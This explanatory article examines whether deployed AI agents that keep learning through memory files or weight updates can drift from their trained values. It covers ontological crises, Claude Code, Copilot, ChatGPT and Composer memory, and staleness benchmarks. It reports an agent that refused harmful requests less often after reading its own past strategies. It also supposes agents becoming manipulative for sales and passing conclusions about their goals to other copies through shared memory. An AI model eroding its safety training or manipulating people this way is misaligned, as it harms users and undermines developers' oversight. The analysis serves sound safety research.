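# Continual learning and persistent memory in deployed AI agents: whether values keep up with a changing world model

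## What is the worry about agents that keep learning after their values are trained?

Continual learning in an AI agent is learning that continues after release and persists beyond a single session. A coding agent does this in a small way when it writes a note about a company's software and reads it back a week later. A developer can do it on a larger scale by retraining a released model on the work it does for customers. Developers do most of the work of shaping an agent's behavior, such as what it refuses to do and whom it tries to help, before release. The worry is that the agent's picture of the world keeps changing after the training that gave it its values has stopped, and values formed around the old picture may not fit the new one.

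### How a language model becomes an agent

Most such agents run on a large language model, a neural network made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights together hold what the model has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. Pre-training and post-training are the two that set the weights.

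In pre-training, developers show the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For a language model, the examples are mainly text, and the model learns to predict what comes next. When a prediction is inaccurate, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. The model develops its own internal features, which pick out patterns in the data and relations between them, because these help with prediction. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which programs generate to resemble real data. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text, helpful or vile, equally well.

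Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. The reward can come from people who compare the model's answers and say which they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct. Some companies also train a model on a written constitution, a document that sets out the character and priorities they hope it will have.

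Value training is the part of training that aims to shape a model's values, such as training on human preferences or on a constitution. Training against a mathematics checker is not value training, because the checker corrects only how well the model performs a task. Value feedback is any signal that corrects an agent's values, during training or later. In practice, developers alternate between all these methods and testing until the model meets the specification.

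The weights a model uses to compute its answers usually stay fixed after release. New information reaches the model through its context window, the text it can read at one time, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on how close weight-based continual learning may be, notes that this window now holds hundreds of pages, but that everything a model learns there is lost when the conversation ends. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

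A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that lets it plan, use tools and act. It can then create files, use websites or pass part of a job to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent that can't retain what it learns is less useful for this kind of work. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, points out that a person who couldn't learn anything new would be hard to employ for knowledge work, however much they already knew. Herd expects agents that can learn on the job to have a large economic advantage.

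In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. These updates may change the agent's weights, the surrounding software, or an external memory (records outside the weights that the agent reads back later). Coding agents that keep instruction files between sessions already meet this definition, though Subramani and colleagues rate current models as very weak at continual learning.

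### World models, values and the diamond maximizer

An agent's world model consists of its beliefs and the concepts it uses to represent them, whether stored in its weights or in a file of notes. Its values are the dispositions that determine which outcomes and actions it prefers. "Goals" means the same thing here, as it does for Herd.

How an agent acts on its values depends on what it believes the world contains. Most learning on the job is harmless in this respect. In one of Herd's examples, an agent stores a note that reports of a certain kind belong in a certain folder, which makes it better at the job without changing what it prefers. In another, an agent thinks over the concept of "people", concludes that it really includes some animals or some AIs, and saves the conclusion. Its values would still be written down as being helpful, harmless and honest to people, but the agent now applies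 them to a different set of beings.

The folder note adds a new fact using old concepts. The revision of "people" is at least a mild ontology change, which is a change in the basic concepts of a world model and not only in the facts stated in them. In a severe ontology change, a concept disappears altogether, and an agent whose values depended on that concept is in an ontological crisis.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a precise version of the problem. It considers agents with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world the agent's concepts can describe, with higher numbers for better states. If such an agent adopts a new set of concepts, the rule may no longer apply to anything. The agent would then predict the world better than before but have no way to rank the outcomes it predicts.

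The best-known illustration is *Diamond maximizer* (2015), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment. It asks how to specify a program that would turn as much of the world as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamond because, unlike happiness or fairness, it is easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If even this goal goes wrong, the cause can't be the vagueness of human values.

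Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a companion page, introduces the change of physics (Arbital was a wiki that hosted much of Yudkowsky's work). Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. The agent's world model represents each atom as an object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers write a utility function that counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. This works as long as atoms are the most basic objects in the agent's world.

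Then the agent discovers nuclear physics. Its best model of the world now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no objects of type 6, so the utility function gives the same result for every possible future. Diamonds still exist, but nothing in the function identifies those arrangements of particles as what it was supposed to count.

A person would readily say that carbon was a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this repair "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody had a general formula for it. An agent that knows about neutrons can see that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier by two neutrons. The old goal didn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because the question could not come up under the old physics. Whoever does the rebinding therefore has to decide whether such a diamond is worth having.

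If the programmers had instead built the agent so that it could consider only worlds made of classical atoms, it would explain its quantum experiments by concluding that it lives in a simulation, run on an enormous computer made of classical atoms. It would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation.

Few deployed agents will overturn physics, but according to the Arbital page, the problem is likely to appear well before that. An agent might find a more efficient way to represent the same diamonds, and a utility function tied to the old representation would no longer identify them. A bigger difference between the diamond example and a language model is that nobody writes the model a utility function over type-6 objects. Its values come from training, as its concepts do. The diamond example illustrates an ontological crisis but doesn't show whether a deployed agent could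 have one.

### The argument

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a later post in the sequence by Subramani and colleagues, describes value training as having a "last-mover advantage" in systems with frozen weights. Value training comes near the end, so no later learning undoes it, and the system people use is roughly the one the developers tested. Continual learning removes this advantage. The post likens deployment to a new phase of post-training in which the agent learns with a different objective, doing its job well, from data that nobody selected with values in mind.

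Ontology change is a minor topic in that post, one of several things that might lead an agent to reconsider what it values. The example is a model that values the welfare of conscious beings and later decides that consciousness doesn't exist. It might keep caring about the intuitive notion, care about something else instead, or end up valuing nothing. The reasoning behind this part of the worry has four premises.

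1. Deployed agents learn things that persist.
2. Some of this learning changes their concepts, and not only their stock of facts.
3. In training, value feedback accompanied such changes. After release it does not.
4. Values do not follow a changed world model by themselves.

Therefore, an agent's values and its world model can come apart after release.

The worry is that an agent's values, applied through the new concepts it learns, may no longer favour the outcomes that value training taught it to favour. This differs slightly from value drift, which is an unintended change in an agent's values over time. In Herd's example, the agent's disposition to be honest to people stays the same, but its concept of people changes. Such a change isn't always bad, since many people might see an agent that came to care about animals as improved.

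How far an agent's values and world model could diverge depends on the kind of learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much greater if updates can take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested and neither people nor monitoring models can read what changed.

Values could also change after release without any change in ontology, so this risk remains even if the four-premise argument fails. An agent rewarded for making sales may become more manipulative, as salespeople sometimes do. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a cruder route, in which continual learning updates the same weights that store value training, so a model that can forget old skills can also forget its safety training.

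Premise 1 is true if even one note is kept after its session and affects a later one. It would be false if developers froze the weights and wiped every record between sessions, and true but irrelevant to the argument if what persisted made no difference to what the agent later believed or did.

It is harder to show that concepts change. Premise 2 requires an agent to acquire a concept that its training did not supply, or to change what an existing concept covers, as with "people". The premise is false if agents at work learn only new facts that fit the concepts they had at release. Pre-training covers an enormous amount of human writing, so models already have many concepts by then, and any current model would already have learned about the discovery that ruined the diamond maximizer.

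Premise 3 makes one claim about training and another about deployment, and either could be wrong. Models may form their concepts in pre-training, before they receive any value feedback. In that case, deployment would not remove feedback that had guided concept formation, and any mismatch between values and world model would have existed from the start. Alternatively, developers may be able to keep giving value feedback on what agents learn after deployment, for example by repeating some value training after each round of weight updates.

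The claim about deployment is plausible because of how present methods work. Chan observes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many alignment techniques assume a single static base model. The abstract of an earlier keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), gives post-training from feedback as an example.

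Premise 4 would be false if values attach to things in the world rather than to one way of representing them. A commenter on the Arbital page takes roughly this view. The commenter argues that whatever process first taught an agent what a "programmer" is can teach it again under the new physics, and that, more likely, the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to will adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The premise would also be false of an agent with a working procedure for translating its values into new concepts, which de Blanc tried to devise for very simple models. It is true if somebody has to step in each time the concepts change, for example to tell the agent that nuclei with six protons are carbon.

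## How do deployed agents go on learning?

Deployed agents learn things that persist, so premise 1 is true. The leading assistants and coding agents can write notes that outlast a conversation, and the software company Cursor has retrained a coding model on its customers' work as often as every five hours. The worry about values depends a good deal on which kind of learning an agent does, because people can read and delete a saved note but can't do the same with a change spread across billions of weights.

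Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field has so far largely treated continual learning as a problem of managing context, which means choosing what text to give the model.

### One note in three sessions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context window and keeps its memory in ordinary text files. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, two kinds of file carry knowledge over from earlier sessions. People write CLAUDE.md files, which contain standing instructions such as how to build the software. Claude writes the other kind itself through a feature called auto memory, which is on by default when Claude Code runs on a user's own machine.

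Suppose a programmer asks Claude to run the tests for a web service, and the tests fail. The programmer explains that the tests need Redis, a database program, running on the same computer, and asks Claude to remember this. Claude saves such facts on request, but could also have saved this one unprompted. It keeps notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find outside information such as a list of known bugs. It skips anything it can work out from the code or that the CLAUDE.md files already cover. Beyond that, the model judges what might be useful in a future conversation.

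Claude stores the note in a small file and adds a line to an index, MEMORY.md. The software records the time of writing. Both files stay on the programmer's computer until the programmer or Claude edits or deletes them.

The programmer comes back a week later. The first conversation is no longer in the context window, and the model's weights haven't changed. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index into the context, whichever is less. This includes the line about Redis but not the longer note. When the programmer asks Claude to run the tests, Claude finds the line, opens the note with its usual file-reading tool, and starts Redis first.

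The agent now behaves differently from the way it did when it failed a week ago, but only because the same model reads a short note before acting, and it can disregard that note. Anthropic describes memory as context that Claude tries to follow, and recommends separate software rules for anything that must happen every time. Still, the note is part of the agent's world model in the sense used here, and it changed what the agent did, so premise 1 is relevant to the argument as well as true.

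By the third session, months later, the team has replaced Redis with another database. The note is now false, and Claude may waste time starting Redis until a failed test or a complaint leads it to correct the file. The note's date gives Claude some reason to doubt it. The index has also grown past 200 lines. Claude Code lets Claude save its latest entry but returns an error with instructions to shorten the file, because nothing past the limit will load next time. Claude then merges some entries, drops others and moves details into separate notes. If only the payment tests ever needed Redis, the merged entry might leave that out.

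*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behavior depends on what they have stored. It describes a cycle in which an agent writes a record, checks it, organizes it, retrieves it and acts on it, and later updates or forgets it. Researchers have concentrated on storing and retrieving records, and have done less on governing, repairing or giving them up. In one of the survey's examples, an agent follows a summary written months earlier instead of fresh evidence because it retrieves the summary more readily.

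### Who decides what an agent remembers

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, would probably catch the stale Redis note. It stores each fact about a codebase with a citation of the code that supports it, and checks the citation against the current code before using the fact. It also deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days. GitHub's documentation from June 2026 describes this memory feature as a public preview, on by default for individual subscribers.

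GitHub (2026) reported a test of this check in a post on building the system. Its engineers planted false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and the agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every test case. The result is encouraging for facts about software, which agents can check against the code. However, Copilot also stores users' preferences, and it can only use its own judgment about whether those still apply. It can't check the code to find a mistake in a note about what somebody wants or what matters in a job.

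OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, saves notes from a conversation once it has been idle for a while. According to *Memories*, OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, a background process extracts what seems useful and consolidates it with earlier material in files on the user's computer. Codex then inserts these memories into later sessions. The feature was off by default at the time. Users can inspect the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits as the main way to control them.

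According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, released in April 2024, saved facts during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember an upcoming trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats to compile what ChatGPT remembers. The 2026 version uses this process as its basis. If a user planned to visit Singapore in July, ChatGPT can later update the memory, without being asked, to show that the trip is in the past.

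Users see only part of what an agent remembers and uses. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, says that the memory summary is high-level and may leave things out. ChatGPT can also list the sources behind a personalised answer, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer. Depending on the user's plan and region, those sources can include old chats, files and connected email.

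Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) took the idea further with a scheduled process, also called dreaming, for companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's platform. The process reviews the sessions and stored memories of several agents to find patterns that no single agent could find alone, such as recurring mistakes or methods that many agents arrive at independently. Developers choose whether it updates the memory automatically or waits for a person to review the changes. The feature was a research preview in May 2026. The legal AI company Harvey reported that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its tests with dreaming.

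Background processes like these make it harder to say who taught the agent something. The person who told Claude about Redis could recognise the note, but a pattern that a program extracts from hundreds of sessions may be a generalisation that nobody involved ever stated or would have made.

Agents can also learn a lot within one long task without writing any memory. Strictly, this isn't continual learning, since it ends with the session, but the distinction has little practical importance if the session lasts for weeks. Even during the session, an instruction that the user gave only in the conversation can disappear when Claude Code compacts a long conversation to free up space, although it reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk.

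### Learning in the weights

A weight update would store the Redis lesson in the model's parameters instead of in a note. Training would adjust those parameters until the model was more likely to start Redis when it met tests of that kind. This could also affect its behavior on other tasks, because they use many of the same weights. There are four main ways to update a model's weights after release, and they are at very different stages of use.

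In test-time training, a model changes some of its own weights while it processes its input. For instance, it might train on a long document, adjusting part of the network to predict that document better. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025) proposes a research architecture of this kind, with a series of memory blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks can adapt to the current text while slow ones retain useful information for longer. Such a system doesn't count as a continual learner if the software resets the weights after each document, because the agent then keeps nothing it learned.

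Other systems write their own training data. In Absolute Zero, a research system, a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them, and then trains on the results. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes it alongside two similar systems, AgentGen and SEAgent. AgentGen has a model generate varied environments and then planning tasks set in them. SEAgent, which operates a computer, identifies where it recently failed and produces harder tasks as it improves. With these methods, people no longer need to collect examples, but they also no longer choose them. Shao and colleagues point out that this gives developers less opportunity to add safety data than in ordinary fine-tuning.

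The clearest example of a product that learns from live use is Composer, the coding model in Cursor's programming software. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Cursor on March 26, 2026. The company releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from users' interactions with it, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs tests to check for regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

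Jackson and colleagues report that, in a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, this training raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The training may include some feedback about values, since a user could be dissatisfied because the agent misrepresented what it had done. But a user who keeps a piece of code has mostly shown that the code works.

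Composer's weights are fixed between releases, so it does not learn continuously as a person does. An individual conversation can change the weights only after Cursor has pooled it with many others. Jackson and colleagues explain that training needs large batches to make progress because the signal from users is noisy. They keep the cycle short so that the data comes from the same version of the model that they are training, or nearly the same.

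Periodic retraining on deployment records is slower and more familiar. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the user has the relevant setting on. By default, it doesn't train on content from business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces. With this kind of retraining, what people tell one model, and what that model writes down about them, can help shape the weights of a later one. If the company repeats its value training and testing on the new model, this looks much more like the ordinary release of a successor than an agent changing on its own.

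Composer, at least as Cursor described it in March 2026, is thus the closest thing to a widely used model with continuously updated weights. The memory features of ChatGPT, Claude Code, Codex and Copilot instead change what the model reads. One reason for developers to be cautious about updating weights is that training indiscriminately on everything an agent has done can damage its existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the slides for *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan is fairly optimistic about this problem, because larger models have more capacity and suffer less interference between old and new learning. Developers can also mix in earlier training data or train only a small set of added weights. Chan still considers most current solutions incomplete, because they learn in a single step and don't build on what they learned before.

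### A formula for updating an agent

Shao and colleagues offer a formalism that covers both notes and weights. They describe an agent by four components that can change:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

M is the language model, mem is the memory, T is the set of tools, and W is the workflow, the order in which the agent or a group of agents carries out the parts of a job. In machine learning, θ usually stands for a model's weights alone, but here it covers the whole agent.

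When the agent works on a task, it produces a trajectory τ, a record of the situations it met and the actions it took. It then receives feedback r, which may come from the environment or from the agent's own critique of its work. An update function f combines all of this into the next version of the agent:

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

In the Redis example, τ is the session in which the tests failed and r is the programmer's correction. The function f adds a file to mem and leaves M unchanged. For Composer, τ covers a very large number of user sessions, r is the reward Cursor computes from the users' reactions, and f changes M.

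Tools and workflows fit the formula too. An agent that writes a small program to convert files and keeps it for next time has changed T. AFlow, one of the systems that Shao and colleagues tested, changes W by searching through possible workflows and keeping those that do well. These changes persist just as a note does, but they mainly affect what the agent can do or how it does a job.

The next task starts from the updated agent, so the changes can accumulate. The designer's aim is to find the f that gives the highest total utility over a sequence of tasks:

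maximise Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here u is a score for each task, which Shao and colleagues note is typically a function of the agent's performance. No separate term represents the agent's values. Its preferences depend on its components, chiefly the model and the contents of its memory, and f can change those preferences as a side effect of improving its performance. By this measure, a sales agent that sold more by becoming manipulative would have improved, unless the manipulation lowered its score.

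The formula alone doesn't imply that values will change. It describes value training before release equally well, and a developer can include value feedback in r or write an f that rejects any update after which the agent fails a test of honesty. But someone has to add the value feedback, because an r that records only whether the code ran contains no information about whether the agent has kept the values it was trained to have.

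### Bounded, legible and private updates

Several properties of an update affect how dangerous it could be. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* places updates on spectrums from bounded to unbounded and from legible to inscrutable, and memories on a spectrum from individual to shared.

A bounded update can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. Text memory is fairly close to bounded, because deleting the Redis file restores exactly the agent that existed before it. Weight updates are less bounded. If each version of Composer starts from the last, many small changes could add up to a large one even though every step passed its tests. Cursor could return to an old version, but it would lose everything the agent had learned since then, including what was useful.

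Text memory is less tightly bounded than this may suggest. Claude Code's 200-line limit applies to the index, not to the notes it points to, and a text's effect doesn't depend much on its length. One agent that Shao and colleagues tested became far less likely to refuse harmful requests after reading strategies distilled from its own past work. Text memory is bounded mostly because people can remove it, which helps only if they notice that something is wrong.

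Changes are easier to notice when people or monitoring models can read the update. Claude Code's notes are in plain language, and a user can browse them with a single command. ChatGPT shows its users a summary of its memory, which may leave things out. A new Composer checkpoint consists of numbers, so Cursor has to test the model or watch it at work to find out what they do. But memory isn't always easier to read than weight updates. Developers can store memories outside the weights as lists of numbers that only the model can use, and researchers may yet learn to read some kinds of weight update.

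Even a readable note can have effects that a reader wouldn't predict. For example, an agent could take the harmless-looking note "Customers are happier when refunds come quickly" as a reason to offer refunds that nobody requested. Shao and colleagues give a similar example.

An error can spread further from a shared memory than from a private one. Claude Code's auto memory stays on one machine, where sessions on the same project use the same files. Copilot keeps a user's preferences private but shares facts about a codebase with other users who have access to it, and its coding agent can use a fact that its code review agent discovered. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that companies can share across many agents, with different permissions for each. When Cursor releases a new version of Composer, all its customers receive what that version has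 learned.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the concern that, with shared memory, one copy of an agent could reach a conclusion about its goals and pass it to the others. The post mostly favours storing what agents learn in text rather than in weights, but it notes a disadvantage of text here. If files hold everything an agent has learned on the job, the agent could set up another agent with the same acquired beliefs by copying the files, without access to the model's weights.

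The products compare roughly as follows.

| System | Where the learning goes | How bounded | How legible | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto memory | Text files | Removable; weights unchanged | Fully readable by the user | Sessions on one project and machine |
| Codex memories | Text files | Removable; weights unchanged | Readable, though not meant for hand editing | Sessions on one user's computer |
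| ChatGPT memory | Compiled memories and past chats | Removable, sometimes from several places | Partly readable through a summary | One user's chats |
| Copilot Memory | Facts and preferences with citations | Removable; unused entries expire | Readable by users and repository owners | Facts across a repository, preferences with one user |
| Claude Managed Agents | Memory files | Removable; human review optional | Readable by the developer | Potentially a whole organisation's agents |
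| Composer | All the model's weights | Tests before each release, but changes can add up | Mostly inscrutable | Users of the current version |

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says that opaque memories shared across many copies would add to the danger of unbounded and inscrutable updates, and expresses the hope that companies won't release agents with unbounded updates to the general public. Composer already has some of these features, but for now Cursor has only one current version to test at each step. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions tailored to particular organisations or types of work, which would give Cursor several changing models to test. Chan's talk considers the same idea on a much larger scale, where every Fortune 500 company has its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute.

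## Can this learning change an agent's concepts, or only add facts?

Agents can change what a concept covers and save the change, which makes a weak version of premise 2 true. It is much less certain that they can acquire a large body of new concepts after release. Deployed agents mostly store ordinary facts and are surprisingly bad at correcting them. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 went far beyond anything in the models' training data, but as far as anyone can tell, the models produced them mostly with concepts they already had.

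### From a new fact to a new concept

When the agent writes a note that the web service's tests need Redis, it adds a fact using concepts the model already had. The agent has learned this fact from the note if it starts Redis before running the tests in a new session, and stops doing so once someone deletes the note.

When the team switches from Redis to another database, the agent has to revise a belief. It has to store the new database's name, stop starting Redis, and correct whatever it inferred from the old belief, such as a note that the computer needs two gigabytes of free memory for Redis. If it gives the right name when asked but still reserves the memory, it has only partly revised the belief.

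Then the company moves the service off its own server and onto a cloud platform, which starts copies of the program when traffic rises and discards them when traffic falls. Many of the agent's notes are about "the server", such as how much memory it has, who may log in to it, and when to restart it. That server no longer exists, so correcting the notes one at a time won't work. The agent has to replace the concept of the server, and many of its other beliefs depend on that concept.

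An agent that had replaced its old concept would stop asking which machine the service runs on. It would fix a fault by changing the template the platform uses to make copies, even if its notes didn't mention that kind of fault. An agent that had learned only the new vocabulary might log in to one copy, repair a file there, and lose the repair an hour later when the platform discarded the copy.

Suppose the agent also has a standing instruction to keep the server running at all times. This is a small version of the diamond maximizer's problem. The agent could keep one copy running forever at the company's expense, keep the service available to customers, or decide that the instruction no longer applies to anything. A current model would almost certainly keep the service available, because its training data included a lot about cloud platforms. It would replace a concept in its notes with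 one that its weights already held. Premise 2 is harder to establish for concepts that training didn't supply.

### How well agents revise what they have stored

Researchers have mostly tested whether agents can revise facts, and the results are poor. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repays a friend for dinner through Venmo. The agent looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching account, sends the money and stores the account in memory. Later the number passes to somebody else, and the agent isn't notified. When the user asks it to repay the friend again, the agent uses the stored account without repeating the lookup and pays a stranger.

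Ren and Zhang's benchmark, StaleWorld, contains 787 tasks in simulated apps. In the standard test, an agent attempts a task six times and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. In one version, the app's records stay the same throughout. In another, after the third attempt, Ren and Zhang change the records that determine the right answer without notifying the agent.

They tested a standard retrieval memory, which finds past notes that resemble the current request, on 700 of the tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 0.834 before the change to 0.184 after it. An agent with no memory at all, which solved every task afresh, scored 0.689. Ren and Zhang also compared each task with its unchanged twin:

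effect of the change = (after − before, changed records) − (after − before, unchanged records)

This came to −0.648, so the silent change accounts for almost all of the fall. The agent with retrieval memory also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, compared with one by the agent without memory.

A fairly simple repair recovered most of the loss. The agent stores each answer with a few queries and their results. Before it reuses the answer, the software reruns the queries and rejects the answer if any result has changed. With this check, the success rate after the change was 0.706, slightly better than having no memory, and each success cost about a quarter less. The model could have found the right answer without the check, but it relied on the stored one instead of looking.

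The queries use the concepts the agent had when it saved the note. They can detect that a phone number now belongs to someone else. If the app stopped using phone numbers, the query would presumably fail and the agent would solve the task from scratch, but that wouldn't reveal which of its other notes rely on every account having a phone number.

A silent change is a hard case, since even a careful person might pay the wrong account. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an easier case, in which the changes come up in conversation. Their benchmark has 234 scenarios about research, shopping and personal finance, each spread over many sessions. For example, a team works out from the size of its project how many outside annotators to hire, and later changes the size. The conversation states that the number of annotators depends on the project's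 size, so the agent only has to notice the change and recompute.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method that Fan and colleagues tried gave the current answer only 20.5% of the time. They raised this to 36.3% with a memory that records which beliefs depend on which others. When one belief changes, the software marks every belief that depends on it so that it can be rechecked. An agent that lost the concept of a server would need something like this on a much larger scale.

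Better lookup would not solve the whole problem. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues put every relevant fact in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed 36 of 306 questions, and AI judges attributed 16 of these failures to the model using an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human annotators gave this explanation less often. The models in the study were also small or cheap, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

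Some designs do revise beliefs gradually. In *PreCoMem* (2026), Zhong, Liu and colleagues give each belief about a user a confidence between 0 and 1. For every new remark, the software computes a surprise score:

effective surprise = reliability of the recalled evidence × mismatch with the remark

If the score is at most 0.2, the agent strengthens the beliefs that the remark supports. Between 0.2 and 0.6, it saves a tentative hypothesis. Above 0.6, it stores the remark as a new fact and lowers its confidence in the beliefs that the remark contradicts. When a coffee drinker takes up tea, the agent can update its belief without overreacting to a single cup of tea. This is a sensible way to track what a person likes, but the agent's concepts of a user, a drink and a preference stay the same.

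These results make premise 2 less likely for agents that learn through notes. An agent that can't recompute how many annotators to hire is unlikely to rebuild its basic concepts and update everything it has stored to match. But the results don't refute the premise, because an agent can write a new concept into one note and leave the old one in twenty others, so that its behavior depends on which note it retrieves. An agent that fails to revise can also have good values and still act wrongly because its notes no longer match the world, as when it sends a friend's money to a stranger.

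### Whether notes can hold a whole new field

Acquiring concepts that nobody put in the training data takes more. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI alignment, points out that a group of mathematicians could spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. He describes this open-ended learning as generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on top of those.

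They can select ideas by testing them against the world, or by using what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. In mathematics, a computer can do the selecting with Lean, a programming language for proofs that accepts only valid steps. But human mathematicians built their subject without any such program, and law, moral philosophy and running a business have no equivalent.

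Byrnes accepted that language models had some discernment, but in January 2025 he thought the publicly available ones lacked a way to build on their earlier choices about which ideas to keep. A person who realizes that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and scientists leave refuted ideas out of the next textbook. A released model could discard an idea only within its context window, which Byrnes considered far more limited than weight updates.

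He explained why in the comments on a later post, *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Suppose a developer removes linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data, along with everything that grew out of it. The developer then puts linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and asks hard questions that the textbooks don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

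Byrnes's argument depends on how a language model processes text. The model produces one token at a time, and it has a fixed number of layers to interpret the text for each token. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student takes these steps over weeks, and her brain changes along the way, so a sentence that was gibberish in the first week makes sense in the fifth. Because the model's weights don't change, it has to take all the steps again for every token, and there may be more steps than layers. Byrnes thinks notes wouldn't help, because they are just more text that the model has to interpret from the beginning.

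A commenter disagreed about the notes, arguing that a model can write its conclusions in plain words, which become input to its earliest layers at the next token. The commenter added that training could teach the model to write explanations that suit how it processes text, and to try a different one when the first doesn't work. The commenter still agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, which Byrnes said nobody had run.

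The dispute is about how many unfamiliar concepts a model can stack on top of one another. A model can certainly use a single new concept that a note defines in familiar terms, or an agent's notes on a company's private jargon would be useless. Byrnes's argument has force when there are dozens of new concepts, each of which makes sense only in terms of the others. He opens his post by warning readers not to infer from this argument that language models can't reach superintelligence.

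In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that long context windows, short memories and detailed documentation can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Most jobs don't require anyone to work out a subject like linear algebra from scratch. Claude Code already uses essentially this method, and HunterJay thinks it has worked badly so far because the notes are hard to write. The model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know and explain it in as few words as possible. Developers could train this skill by rewarding a model for how well its successors perform with its notes, though HunterJay had not tested the idea.

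HunterJay illustrates how much room there is with some made-up numbers. Suppose a context window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, which leaves 500,000 for memories. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each would use 10,000 tokens a day:

500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50 days

At 1,000 tokens a day, the space for notes would last more than a year. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes and compress them.

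HunterJay concedes that notes only supply information, and that real gains in intelligence would have to wait for the next model. HunterJay and Byrnes could both be right if notes are enough for answering a company's phones but not for founding a new science. In that case, most deployed agents will rarely need to learn deep new concepts, and those that do will probably need new weights. These could come with the next release or from updates in between, since fine-tuning can shift a model's whole picture of the world.

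### How much the mathematical systems of 2026 learned

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture. That claim is now out of date. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof.

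These systems clearly do more than repeat facts from their training data, but new theorems don't necessarily require new concepts. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay published before the autumn results, credits AI with finding unexpected connections between subjects but observes that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem.

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis fits that description. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof needed none and relied instead on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, one of the number theorists whose techniques the proof drew on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

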